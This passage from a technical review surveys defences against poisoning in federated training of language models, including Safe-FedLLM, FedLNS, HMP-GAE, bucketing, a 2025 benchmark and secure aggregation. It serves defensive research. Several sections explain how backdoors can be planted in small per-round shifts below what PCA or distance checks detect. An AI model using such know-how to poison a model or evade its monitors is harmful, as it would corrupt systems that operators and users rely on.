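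On Llama, all three versions of Safe-FedLLM restored most or all of the lost safety. On Qwen, the Step-Level and Client-Level versions did worse than Divide-and-Conquer in this combination but better in the other three. Only the Shadow-Level version worked well throughout, including in the Llama tests where half of the clients were malicious.

Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional statistical defences fail on LoRA updates, but their experiment has only three updates per round, too few to test those defences fairly. With three updates, Krum's condition 2f + 2 < n doesn't allow even one attacker. When three of the ten clients are malicious, attackers make up the majority of the three selected clients in 18% of rounds. PCA is also limited, because three centred updates span only two dimensions. A probe that judges each client separately avoids these problems, so the results reflect the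 small rounds more than the use of LoRA.

The Client-Level probe caught every malicious update in the Llama detection tests. It also flagged between 2.5% and 17% of honest updates, depending on the datasets and the number of attackers. These percentages are consistent with only 60 updates per test, from three clients in each of the first 20 rounds. The Shadow-Level version misclassified fewer than 1% of training steps in either direction.

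The labelled examples may explain much of this accuracy. The probe's training set excluded the conversations used in the federated runs but came from the same four datasets. The probe could therefore have learned to tell BeaverTails from LMSYS-Chat, for instance, without learning anything general about malicious training. It might flag an honest client that trains on refusals of harmful requests and miss an attacker with a different aim.

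Tao and colleagues also show a plot in which honest and malicious updates form separate groups, but one of the methods used to make it, linear discriminant analysis, uses the labels to find directions that separate the groups. When each update contains tens of thousands of numbers and there are far fewer updates than that, such a method can separate almost any labelled groups, so the detection rates on new updates are better evidence than the plot.

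The probe becomes less precise as the shared model changes, so the Step-Level and Client-Level versions fix each client's weight after round 20. This makes them vulnerable to the on-off attack, because a client that behaves well for the first 20 rounds keeps its full weight for the remaining 80.

Safe-FedLLM adds little computation. Training took 2 hours 40 minutes with it and 2 hours 35 minutes without it, but the Shadow-Level version raised memory use from about 21 to 41 GB.

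### FedLNS

A server without labelled examples of attacks can still screen updates by examining a small part of each one, if malicious training leaves a trace there. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks for that trace in the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing between the other parts of a language model. These layers have few parameters and occur throughout the network.

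The server calls the change in a client's normalisation parameters its signature, and keeps the latest signature from every client it has seen. In each round, it takes these steps:

1. Replace the stored signatures of the clients taking part.
2. Find the median of each parameter's changes across all stored signatures, and the median distance from that median.
3. Subtract the median from each current client's value and divide by the median distance.
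4. Fit the resulting vectors with one bell-shaped group and then with two.
5. If two groups fit better, keep the clients in the group closer to the stored medians. Otherwise, keep everyone.
6. Average the full updates of the clients that remain.

Scoring clients with medians makes a few extreme values easier to detect, because those values have little effect on the medians. Suppose five clients change a parameter by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50. The median is 2 and the median distance from it is 1, so the last client scores (50 − 2) / 1 = 48. With the mean and standard deviation, the same client would score only 2, because its own value inflates both.

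The server chooses between one group and two using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a closer fit but penalises extra parameters. This is meant to avoid the weakness of k-means clustering, which always splits the clients in two. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, forcing two groups gave almost the same results. One possible reason is that a group of one client can fit that client almost perfectly, and this closer fit may outweigh the penalty even when every client is honest.

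The stored signatures help when attackers outnumber honest clients in a single round. The tests had 200 clients, with 20 chosen at random per round. If 80 of the 200 are malicious, they form a majority in about 11% of rounds, but most of the stored signatures still come from honest clients. The server did not change the model until it had signatures from 100 clients, which takes about seven rounds.

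### Results for FedLNS

The malicious clients replaced every token the model was supposed to predict with a random one, and otherwise trained normally. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of language model and compared them by perplexity. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

The table shows the results with 40% malicious clients. "Best alternative" is whichever of six other methods had the lowest perplexity in that test.

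| Model and text | Honest clients' data | Best alternative | FedLNS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, WikiText | Similar | 1,450 | 1,282 | 11.6% |
| GPT-style, WikiText | Different | 1,580 | 1,287 | 18.6% |
| BERT-style, Shakespeare | Similar | 726 | 698 | 3.9% |
| BERT-style, Shakespeare | Different | 732 | 658 | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | Similar | 229 | 217 | 5.0% |
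| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | Different | 233 | 220 | 5.7% |

The largest reduction, 18.57%, brought the GPT-style model close to the perplexity of 1,211 that plain averaging reached without an attack. The BERT-style results are less certain. With different data, FedLNS beat the best alternative, plain averaging, by 74 points of perplexity, but plain averaging's results had a standard deviation of 83 across three runs. In the same setting without attackers, FedLNS did worse than plain averaging, at 644 compared with 576.

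Despite their names, these models were very small. They had 12 to 16 layers and a width of 256, whereas the 7-billion-parameter models in the LoRA example have a width of 4,096. Their layer sizes and vocabularies imply that they had roughly 17 to 38 million parameters each. The researchers trained them from scratch, and the GPT-style model learned very little, as its perplexities above 1,000 show. An attack on a capable model might leave a different trace in the updates.

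The signatures in these tests contained roughly 8,000 to 13,000 numbers. A signature from a LLaMA-type model with 7 billion parameters would contain about 266,000, still a tiny share of the update. But LoRA clients usually freeze the normalisation layers, so every signature would be zero and the method would have nothing to compare.

Li and colleagues prove that changes in normalisation parameters directly affect which tokens a model is likely to output. Changes in other parameters do too, so the proof doesn't show that every harmful update must change the normalisation layers in an unusual way. Their threat model excludes attackers who imitate benign signatures, create false identities or reset their client IDs.

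### HMP-GAE

HMP-GAE, the hypergraph method that scores products and averages factors, compares clients in groups rather than in pairs. It needs neither labelled updates nor clean data on the server.

A neural network reduces each client's update to a short vector, and the server groups each client with its nearest neighbours. Each group is a "hyperedge", a link that can join more than two clients. The network averages the vectors within each group, then assigns each client the average of its groups. Both steps include learned layers. The network then uses the results to predict which clients belonged to which groups.

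A client gets a low weight if the network reconstructs its connections badly or if its vector has changed a lot since the previous round. The network trains on the current updates in every round, including the malicious ones. This procedure doesn't guarantee that malicious clients are harder to reconstruct than honest ones. For example, colluders who send nearly identical updates could form a very predictable group.

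Li and colleagues tested HMP-GAE on Qwen 2.5 (about 0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (about 1.2 billion), with seven clients, two of them malicious. The clients used LoRA to train the models to sort news articles and questions by topic. The table gives accuracy averaged over 50 rounds.

| Method | News, Qwen | News, Llama | Questions, Qwen | Questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 85.7% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
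| FoolsGold | 88.0% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| FLTrust | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| HMP-GAE | 89.0% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% |

HMP-GAE beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. In the news tests, it reduced the weights of both malicious clients to almost zero and kept all five honest ones. FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates repeatedly point in similar directions, also excluded one honest client for most of the training.

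The results don't include plain averaging or a run without attackers, so we can't tell how much damage the attack did. The paper limits the length of malicious changes but doesn't explain how the attackers in the experiments chose them, so the high detection rate may reflect an attack that was easy to detect.

The paper is also inconsistent about the detector's input. Its equations use the products BA, but its description of the experiments mentions the "flattened low-rank update", which suggests the factors. If LoRA were applied to every attention and feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.2, the products would have about 970 million entries per client. A first detector layer with only 64 outputs would need 62 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the model itself. The experiments probably used the factors, which would block the sign-reversal attack but bring back the ambiguity. A server could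 instead use the trace formula to compute exact inner products of the full changes, and find each client's nearest neighbours from those.

### Weight statistics

*Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense* (Berns, Akai and colleagues, APSIPA 2025) uses the smallest description of an update. The server reduces each layer's weights to eight statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, two quartiles and the number of weights more than one standard deviation from the mean. It then gives these to a classifier trained on labelled examples of normal and abnormal training.

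The experiment used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Ten clients trained for ten rounds. In ten of the 20 training runs, one client had the wrong label on 10% of its reviews. Five kinds of classifier detected the abnormal cases with 93% to 98% accuracy. Classifiers given only the first weight in each layer reached 69% to 82%.

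These figures are surprisingly high for an attack that changed about 1% of all labels. There were only 20 runs, and a model's weights change little from one round to the next, so the classifier may have learned to recognise individual runs. This would inflate the accuracy if rounds from the same run appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier's labels also describe whole training runs, so the test shows whether it can detect a problem, but a server would still have to find the client responsible.

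The statistics describe the range of values in a layer but not which parameter holds which value. If a client reversed the sign of its entire update, it would push the model in the opposite direction, but each layer's standard deviation and quartiles would barely change, provided that the update was small and unrelated to the existing weights. Berns and colleagues note that their method scales easily, with even a 96-layer model needing only 768 statistics, but so few statistics leave out most of what an attacker could change.

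### Which tests reached billions of parameters

| Method | Parameters inspected per client | Model size | Prior knowledge needed | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM | First-layer LoRA B matrices, about 41,000 numbers for Llama | 7 and 8 billion | Labelled honest and malicious updates, and shared starting factors | Training on harmful material by 20% to 50% of ten clients |
| FedLNS | Normalisation layers, roughly 8,000 to 13,000 numbers | Roughly 17 to 38 million | Lasting client identities and an honest majority | Random target tokens from 10% to 40% of 200 clients |
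| HMP-GAE | The LoRA update, as products or factors | 0.5 and 1.2 billion | Updates from the previous round | Unspecified malicious updates from two of seven clients |
| Weight statistics | All weights in six layers, reduced to 48 statistics per round | About 66 million | Labelled normal and abnormal training runs | Wrong labels on 10% of one client's data, out of ten clients |

Safe-FedLLM and the larger HMP-GAE test used models with more than a billion parameters, but their clients trained only LoRA factors. A Safe-FedLLM client using the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained 3.41 million numbers. The smallest FedLNS model produced updates about five times that long, and BERT, the largest model in RandEigen's tests, has about 40 times that many parameters. So none of these experiments tested detection on updates with billions of numbers. A server receives updates of that size when clients train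 every parameter of a large model, as in pretraining runs with outside contributors.

Safe-FedLLM uses model sizes that are realistic for federations that use LoRA, but its three updates per round are too few to show how well PCA would work on LoRA updates from 50 organisations. Testing this would take little compute, because the server could use the trace formula to calculate all the inner products exactly in less than a second.

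## Tests with differing honest clients and attackers who know the defence

Most experiments so far gave honest clients similar data, which makes an unusual update good evidence of an attack. In a real federation, one hospital may treat a disease that the others rarely see. Its honest update can then be much further from the average than a malicious update that stays within the normal range.

Suppose 50 clients train a model with one parameter. Forty-four ordinary hospitals send 1.0, an honest hospital with unusual patients sends 3.0, and five malicious clients send 1.2 each. The honest average is 47/45, or 1.044. If the server averages everything, it gets 1.060, a bias of 0.016. If it first removes the update farthest from the others, which is the unusual hospital's 3.0, it gets 1.020, a bias of 0.024. The result is worse than with no defence because the server removed an honest update.

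### An error that no rule can avoid

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that no defence can always recover the honest clients' average when their data differ. Their proof compares two federations of 50 clients. In the first, all the clients are honest, but five have unusual data and send the update *a*, while the other 45 send 0. In the second, 45 honest clients send 0 and five malicious clients send *a*. The server receives the same updates in both cases, but the correct average is 0.1*a* in the first and 0 in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05*a* in one of them.

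The more honest clients differ, the larger a can be. Let ζ be the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest client's noise-free update and the honest average. In the first federation, ζ² = 0.1 × 0.9 × a², so a is about 3.3ζ and the unavoidable error is about 0.17ζ. For a small malicious fraction ε, the unavoidable error is about ½ζ√ε.

The earlier argument about a single coordinate had the same form, but it concerned noise, which clients can reduce by training on more examples. More examples don't reduce ζ, because it comes from lasting differences between the clients' datasets. Karimireddy and colleagues state the result for the finished model, whose true gradient can still have a squared length of εζ²/4 however long training lasts. If clients in the running example typically differed by 8,400σ, which is the length of the true update, five malicious clients out of 50 could cause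 an error of at least 1,400σ.

The bound no longer applies if honest clients increasingly agree during training. A model with enough parameters may fit every client's data at once, which makes every honest client's gradient zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can converge to a correct solution if the squared differences between clients' gradients stay below B² times the squared length of the average gradient. They require B² < 1/(60cε), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, clients' gradients could differ from the average by at most 41% of its length.

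In tests on digit classifiers, B² fell as the model grew, so billions of parameters might help. But no model can satisfy two clients who want different answers to the same prompt. A model that fits all the honest data can also contain a backdoor, because the honest data have no examples of the attacker's trigger.

Bounds based on ζ alone also don't cover some simple tasks. Suppose two clients' gradients for a one-parameter model are w and 3w. They differ by 2w, which grows without limit, so no fixed ζ can bound the difference. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call the earlier lower bounds "essentially vacuous" for this reason. They let the differences between clients grow with the size of the average gradient, prove a new lower bound, and give a method that matches it. Under their assumptions, the largest fraction of malicious clients that any method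 can withstand is below one half.

### Averaging updates in random groups

Robust rules can fail when clients differ, even if nobody attacks. If about half of the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, the average is close to 0. Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1, because they are designed to find a typical client's update, which doesn't exist here.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of s, averages each group and passes the averages to Krum or another rule. In the example above with s = 2, about half of the pairs average to 0, the right answer.

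Averaging updates in groups of s reduces the variance between honest groups by a factor of s, but one malicious client can corrupt its whole group. With 50 clients in pairs, five malicious clients can corrupt five of the 25 groups, which doubles the malicious fraction from 10% to 20%. With groups of five, they can corrupt five of the ten groups, so honest groups are no longer a majority.

The table gives test accuracy for digit classifiers trained by clients that each held examples of only one or a few digits. The first test had no attackers, but each digit was about half as common as the one before. In the second, the digits were equally common and five of the 25 clients used the mimic attack, which copies an honest client's update.

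| Rule | No attack | No attack, in pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Pairing clients helped every rule based on finding a typical client. Centred clipping worked almost as well without pairing, probably because it keeps part of every update. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use, but the server's clipping threshold has to suit how much the clients differ.

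Bucketing can also fail by chance to reduce the differences between updates. If the shuffle pairs two clients with the same rare data, their average is as unusual as either update alone. *Fixing by Mixing* shows that bucketing therefore can't guarantee a reduction in every round, even without attackers. Its proposed method replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, and had consistently lower error than bucketing in a direct comparison.

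Grouping also makes it harder for the server to identify attackers, because a suspicious pair usually contains one honest client and the server can't tell which one it is. It weakens PCA slightly too. In the running example, averaging in pairs halves a malicious client's shift but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the smallest shift that PCA can detect rises from 363σ to about 457σ.

### One attacker among 1,000 clients

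Suppose a detector always catches malicious clients and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one client in 1,000 is malicious, it flags that client and about 50 of the 999 honest ones, so only about 2% of the flagged clients are malicious.

The same detector looks much better in a typical experiment. When 20% of clients are malicious, 83% of the clients it flags are malicious. That share falls to 69% when 10% of clients are malicious and to 17% when 1% are. For even half of the flagged clients to be malicious in the earlier case, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

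The Client-Level version of Safe-FedLLM flagged between 2.5% and 17% of honest updates, so a 5% false-alarm rate is not unusually high. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients, especially when some attackers aim to reduce overall accuracy and others to change chosen predictions.

The effect of false alarms over many rounds depends on their cause. If they are random, an honest client has a 0.6% chance of avoiding them for 100 rounds, so a server that expelled clients after one alarm would lose 993 of its 999 honest clients. Waiting for three alarms in a row solves this problem, because an honest client has about one chance in 8,000 of being flagged in any three consecutive rounds.

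If unusual data causes the false alarms, the same 50 honest clients trigger them every time, so waiting doesn't help. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 clients write in a language that no other client uses. If the 50 clients the server removes include all 20, it loses only 5% of its clients but all of its data in that language.

Overall accuracy can easily hide this kind of loss, as the digit experiment without attackers shows. The median's accuracy fell moderately, to 80.4%, but the two most common digits made up about 75% of the test images and the top three about 88%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with Krum and the two kinds of median had learned only the top two or three digits. The four rarest digits together made up about 1.5% of the test images, so even a model with 98% accuracy might not recognise any of them. A server that removes clients would need to measure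 accuracy separately for each group that matters.

### The 2025 benchmark

Most defence papers test only a few attacks, often with their own settings. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences, using two datasets, two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, or 2,040 combinations in total. They used LeNet-5, a digit classifier with about 60,000 parameters, for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

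In half of the tests, clients had similar data. In the other half, the researchers drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. Smaller values make the mixes more unequal, and at 0.5 a few of the ten classes usually dominate a client's data.

In one training method, clients took a single training step before sending an update, and apparently 24 of the 50 clients were malicious. In the other, clients trained for longer, and 4 of 20 were malicious. The table shows the single-step method's average accuracy under the eight untargeted attacks.

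| Defence | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
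| MultiKrum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% |
| Krum with bucketing | 52.1% | 26.4% | 41.1% | 24.2% |

FLAME groups updates by the angles between them, shrinks long ones and adds noise to the model. Divide-and-Conquer, which scores clients along the direction in which their updates vary most, was almost as good as FLTrust when clients had similar data. When the clients' data differed, its advantage over plain averaging on CIFAR-10 fell from 18 percentage points to one. FLTrust kept most of its accuracy, but its trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

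Divide-and-Conquer did much better in the tests with longer local training, reaching 76.5% on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data and 75.4% when their data differed. Zhang and colleagues credit the longer training, which they think makes updates more stable. But those tests also had a much smaller share of malicious clients, so either difference could explain the improvement.

Divide-and-Conquer came second to FLTrust on both datasets, averaged over both training methods and both ways of dividing the data. It also took 735 times as long per round as plain averaging in a timing test on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the matrix decomposition. Using the Gram matrix would probably avoid much of that computation.

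Krum with bucketing had the lowest average accuracy on both datasets, but the tests included more malicious clients than it is meant to handle. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, it requires 2f + 2 < n/s, where f is the number of malicious clients, n is the total number of clients and s is the bucket size. With two clients per bucket, this allows 11 malicious clients out of 50 or three out of 20, while the tests had 24 and four. The 24 attackers would corrupt about 18 of the 25 buckets on average.

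The benchmark also included seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors. The table gives the average share of targeted examples that the attacked models classified as the attacker wanted.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| MultiKrum | 32.5% | 8.6% |

MultiKrum was among the weaker defences against untargeted attacks but had the lowest backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10. The best defence therefore depends on the attacker's goal, which the server's operator usually doesn't know.

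The backdoors were hard to detect from accuracy because they barely lowered it. On MNIST, BadNets, a standard backdoor attack, succeeded on 73% of its targets, averaged over all defences, while average accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 95.1% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 74% of its targets and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

Some of these attacks were designed to avoid distance checks, and one specifically to defeat Krum, but none was designed to defeat PCA. The comparison is therefore biased in favour of Divide-and-Conquer over Krum.

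### Attackers who don't coordinate

PCA finds attackers by what their updates have in common, so attackers who act separately might be harder to find. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies attackers who want to reduce overall accuracy but never communicate. Each one knows only the data on its own device and the shared models the server has sent it. The paper reports that the attack got past eight defences in tests on six datasets and did more damage than six earlier attacks. Trusted data on the server helped limit the damage.

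Attackers who don't communicate can still send similar updates if they have the same aim. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, updates from clients that independently flipped the same labels formed a visible group.

If the attackers' updates point in unrelated directions, they are harder to detect but move the average less. Five clients that each shift their update by 84,000σ in the same direction move the average of 50 updates by 8,400σ. If the five directions are at right angles to each other, the clients move the average by about 3,800σ in total, and by about 1,700σ along any one of the five directions.

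### Why a backdoor can develop slowly

An attacker who wants to stop the model from learning has to counteract the honest clients' updates in every round. In the running example, the true update is 8,400σ long. To cancel it, five malicious clients out of 50 would each need a shift of about 84,000σ, 230 times the smallest shared shift that PCA can detect under ideal conditions.

Honest clients' training does less to undo a backdoor, because the trigger doesn't appear in their data. Small changes can therefore build up. Suppose a backdoor needs a total shift of 3,000σ in one direction. Over 100 rounds, that is 30σ per round, or 300σ from each of the five clients, which is below the 363σ that PCA can detect.

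The 3,000σ figure is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much larger or smaller. Honest training can also weaken a backdoor by accident, because it changes parameters the backdoor relies on. Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin, an attack that aims to make backdoors last longer. On average, it succeeded on 52% of its targets on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10, a lower rate than BadNets on both datasets.

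Slow attacks can also reduce overall accuracy if honest updates are noisy enough to hide a steady bias. Karimireddy and colleagues say the strongest attacks on clients with similar data work this way.

### Evidence from several rounds

FLDetector predicts each client's update and flags clients whose updates don't match. It starts from the client's previous update and adds the expected change in the gradient. When the model's parameters change from w to w′, that change is about H(w′ − w), where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). For example, a client with the loss (w − 3)² has the gradient 2(w − 3), which is −4 at w = 1. The second derivative is 2, so the predicted gradient at w = 1.5 is −4 + 2 × 0.5 = −3, which is correct.

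The full Hessian is far too large to compute, so the server estimates its effect from earlier rounds.

In a large model, the prediction error has the same weakness as other distances. The new and previous updates both contain noise, so a sudden shift of 17,000σ would increase the error by only 1%, the same as for the distance between two clients. A shift that stays constant across rounds would not increase the error at all, because the prediction already includes it.

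FLANDERS, the rival method in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, forecasts all the clients' models together. The server arranges them in a table with one column per client and fits a model that predicts each table from the previous one. The server then flags clients whose models are far from the forecast. The method requires neither an honest majority nor an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

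The method assumes that honest training is more predictable than an attack. To test this, the researchers followed one honest and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds and measured how much information each model gave about the next. The honest client was significantly more predictable than the malicious one under all four attacks. But two clients are a small sample, and all the attacks were untargeted. A client that trains normally on data containing a backdoor might be just as predictable as an honest one.

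When a client misses a round, the FLANDERS server fills that client's column with the current shared model. In a system where the same phone rarely returns, most of the table would consist of these substitutes. The standard form of this forecast also uses a d-by-d matrix, so with billions of parameters the server would have to shorten the updates first.

PCA on the sum of each client's updates over 100 rounds can reveal a steady shift of 36σ per round, so it would expose the slow backdoor above. However, five hospitals that treat the same rare disease would also send updates that share a lasting difference from those of other clients. PCA would reveal both groups without showing which was malicious.

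Adding up updates also works only if the same clients stay malicious. FLANDERS assumes that the attacker picks a new random set of clients in every round. With five of 50 clients malicious at a time, each client would be malicious in about ten rounds out of 100, give or take three. The totals of typical clients would then differ by only about three shifts, compared with 100 between a permanent attacker and an honest client. Such an attacker would need access to nearly every client at some point, which is a much stronger assumption than control of five.

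Once someone notices a wrong prediction, the server has better evidence. FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, uses stored training records to work out which clients contributed to that prediction. It identified malicious clients with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in all the experiments, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest clients. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of the honest clients, which was at least eight. But tracing can begin only after an attack has succeeded and someone has found an example of it.

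### Are small changes harmless?

A defence can be useful without identifying an attacker, because it may limit the attacker to changes too small to do much harm. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 tests, for example, the attack designed to evade Divide-and-Conquer did so only with shifts this small.

The benchmark has a similar result for the Little Is Enough attack. With similar clients, single-step training and CIFAR-10, average accuracy across all defences was 74.4%, compared with 74.7% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues think the attack's standard settings were too weak for this dataset, so a stronger version might have done more damage.

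When honest clients differ, an attacker can make much larger changes without standing out, which may be why Divide-and-Conquer did so badly on FEMNIST. Min-Max attackers keep their updates within the greatest distance between any two honest updates. On MNIST with single-step training, this attack reduced average accuracy from 96.9% to 87.2% when clients had similar data, and from 93.7% to 27.6% when their data differed. With longer training and only 4 malicious clients out of 20, the attack still reduced accuracy to 35.2% when data differed. In the single-step tests, random noise, which doesn't depend on how much honest clients differ, did slightly less damage when clients' data differed than when it was similar.

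The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. Under the Min-Max attack with single-step training, accuracy was 67.1% when clients had similar data and 49.9% when their data differed, but part of that drop also occurred without an attack. With longer training, the accuracies were 73.9% and 71.7%.

The evidence that small changes are enough to plant a backdoor is weaker than the high success rates suggest. MultiKrum stopped most of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 using only distances between updates, so many of the malicious updates must have differed noticeably from honest ones. The benchmark's most relevant test is Alternating Minimization, an attack that tries to plant a backdoor while keeping its updates close to honest ones. It succeeded on 43% of its targets on MNIST but only 5% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues note that such attacks need careful tuning for each dataset, so the low figure on CIFAR-10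 may be due to poor settings rather than a limit of the attack.

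## What deployed systems do to check contributors

Every detector described so far needs a server that can read each client's update. Operators of phone fleets often choose not to let their servers do this, because an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. Organisers of open pretraining runs, in which strangers train a language model together over the internet, can read every update they receive.

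### Secure aggregation with three clients

In secure aggregation, clients add random numbers, called masks, to their updates, and the masks cancel out in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 1, 2 and 3. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 20 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. The first client in each pair adds the secret number to its update and the second subtracts it. A sends 1 + 20 + 7 = 28, B sends 2 − 20 + 11 = −7, and C sends 3 − 7 − 11 = −15. The server adds the three messages and gets 6, the sum of the updates.

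The server would have received the same messages if the updates had been 0, 0 and 6 and the secrets 20, 8 and 13. A real system draws the masks at random from a fixed range, and numbers that pass the end of the range wrap around to the start, like hours on a clock. Any three updates that add up to 6 are then equally consistent with the messages. The system must also be able to recover the masks of phones that drop out, because those masks would no longer cancel.

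The server now has only one vector per round, so it can't use Krum, the median or spectral filtering, which all compare updates. If one of five clients sends −104, as in the first example of an attack, the server gets a total of −100 but can't identify which client caused it.

As a compromise, a server could run secure aggregation separately in small groups and compare the groups' totals. Suppose it splits the 50 clients of the running example into ten groups of five, and the five attackers are in five different groups. The smallest shared shift that PCA can detect then rises from 363σ to about 730σ. Even above that level, the server would see the groups separate into two sets of five but couldn't tell which set contained the attackers.

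### Clipping, noise and trusted hardware

Norm clipping still works under secure aggregation if each phone clips its own update before masking it, but an attacker who has altered the phone's software can skip the clipping.

The server can also add random noise to the sum of the clients' updates. Together with clipping, this provides differential privacy, a guarantee that no single client's data can change the likely outcome of training much. Google has reported using both clipping and noise to train language models for its Gboard keyboard.

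Noise also hides the effect of a single attacker in a single round. Suppose the maximum length of an update is C and the noise in the sum has standard deviation C in every coordinate. A malicious client that obeys the limit can shift the sum by at most C, or one standard deviation of the noise in any direction. But ten colluding clients can shift it by up to ten standard deviations, and one client that repeats its shift over 100 rounds can reach ten standard deviations of the accumulated noise.

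This much noise is practical only with many clients and a fairly small model. With a million parameters, an honest update in the running example would be about 1,000σ long. If 10,000 phones took part and C were 1,000σ, the noise in the average would be 0.1σ per coordinate, the same size as the true update. With 50 clients and 7 billion parameters, the noise would be about 1,700σ per coordinate, and the model would learn nothing.

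Trusted hardware could make detection possible again. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, and they can prove which program is running inside it. Phones can encrypt their updates so that only an approved program can open them. Meta and Google have described systems that combine updates in this way. Such a program could compute the Gram matrix, discard updates from suspicious clients and release only the average of the rest. Clients would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program instead of the server's operator.

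### Proofs about hidden updates

A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden value has some property without revealing anything else about it. RoFL and ACORN, two systems built for secure aggregation, have each client prove that its update is no longer than a set limit. EIFFeL can enforce other public rules, such as a minimum cosine similarity to a reference update, and its clients help verify each other's proofs. RiseFL checks the length with a random projection.

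These rules apply to one update at a time. A length proof blocks the −104 in the first example but accepts any harmful update of normal length.

Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far more computation than the calculation itself. *Kick Bad Guys Out! Conditionally Activated Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning* (Han, Wu and colleagues) reports timings for proofs that check the server rather than the clients. The server can read every client's model, and it proves to the clients that it ran its detector honestly. For a small image classifier, the proof took 33 seconds to generate on a 16-core machine and 3 milliseconds for clients to verify. It covered only the second-to-last layer, with 7,936 of the model's roughly 1.2 million parameters. The proof for the largest circuit tested took 100 seconds.

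Han and colleagues' detector first checks whether any client's model points in an unusual direction compared with earlier models. If so, it measures each model's distance from a reference and removes models whose distance is more than λ standard deviations above the mean. They call this the "3σ rule", but a threshold of 3 would remove no one in their default test with ten clients, where no distance can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. In most tests they set λ to 0.5. If honest clients' distances follow a bell curve, that setting removes about 31% of honest clients whenever a false alarm triggers the second step.

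Han and colleagues measured a proving time of about 26 microseconds per element of the circuit. At that speed, one client would need about two days to prove the squares of 7 billion hidden numbers, but less than four minutes for a LoRA update of 8.4 million numbers. Proof systems designed for length checks may be faster, but the work still grows with the number of parameters.

Random projection reduces the number of squares the client has to prove. The client first commits to its update so that it can't change the numbers later. The server then announces 1,000 random vectors, and the client proves an upper limit on the sum of the squared inner products between its update and those vectors. The client still has to process all 7 billion numbers, but it multiplies most of them only by public values, which is much easier to prove than multiplying hidden values together.

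The result is approximate, and with 1,000 vectors the projected squared length has a standard deviation of 4.5%. If the server accepts squared lengths up to 27% above the expected value, an honest update exactly at the limit fails less than once in a million attempts, and an update 32% longer than the limit passes less than once in a million. The client must commit to its update before learning the vectors, or it could hide a large change in a direction perpendicular to all of them.

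### How many phones an attacker controls

In their study of production systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that phone fleets need much less protection than most experiments suggest. Many experiments assume that 20% or more of the phones are compromised, but they considered 0.1% or less realistic because an attacker would have to take over an enormous number of devices to exceed that. At that level, they found that simple defences such as norm clipping were enough against attacks on overall accuracy.

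If 0.1% of a million phones are malicious and the server samples 1,000 phones per round, the sample contains one malicious phone on average and none in about 37% of rounds. PCA would have little to detect with so few attackers in a round. A clipped update from one phone could move the average by at most a thousandth of the clipping limit.

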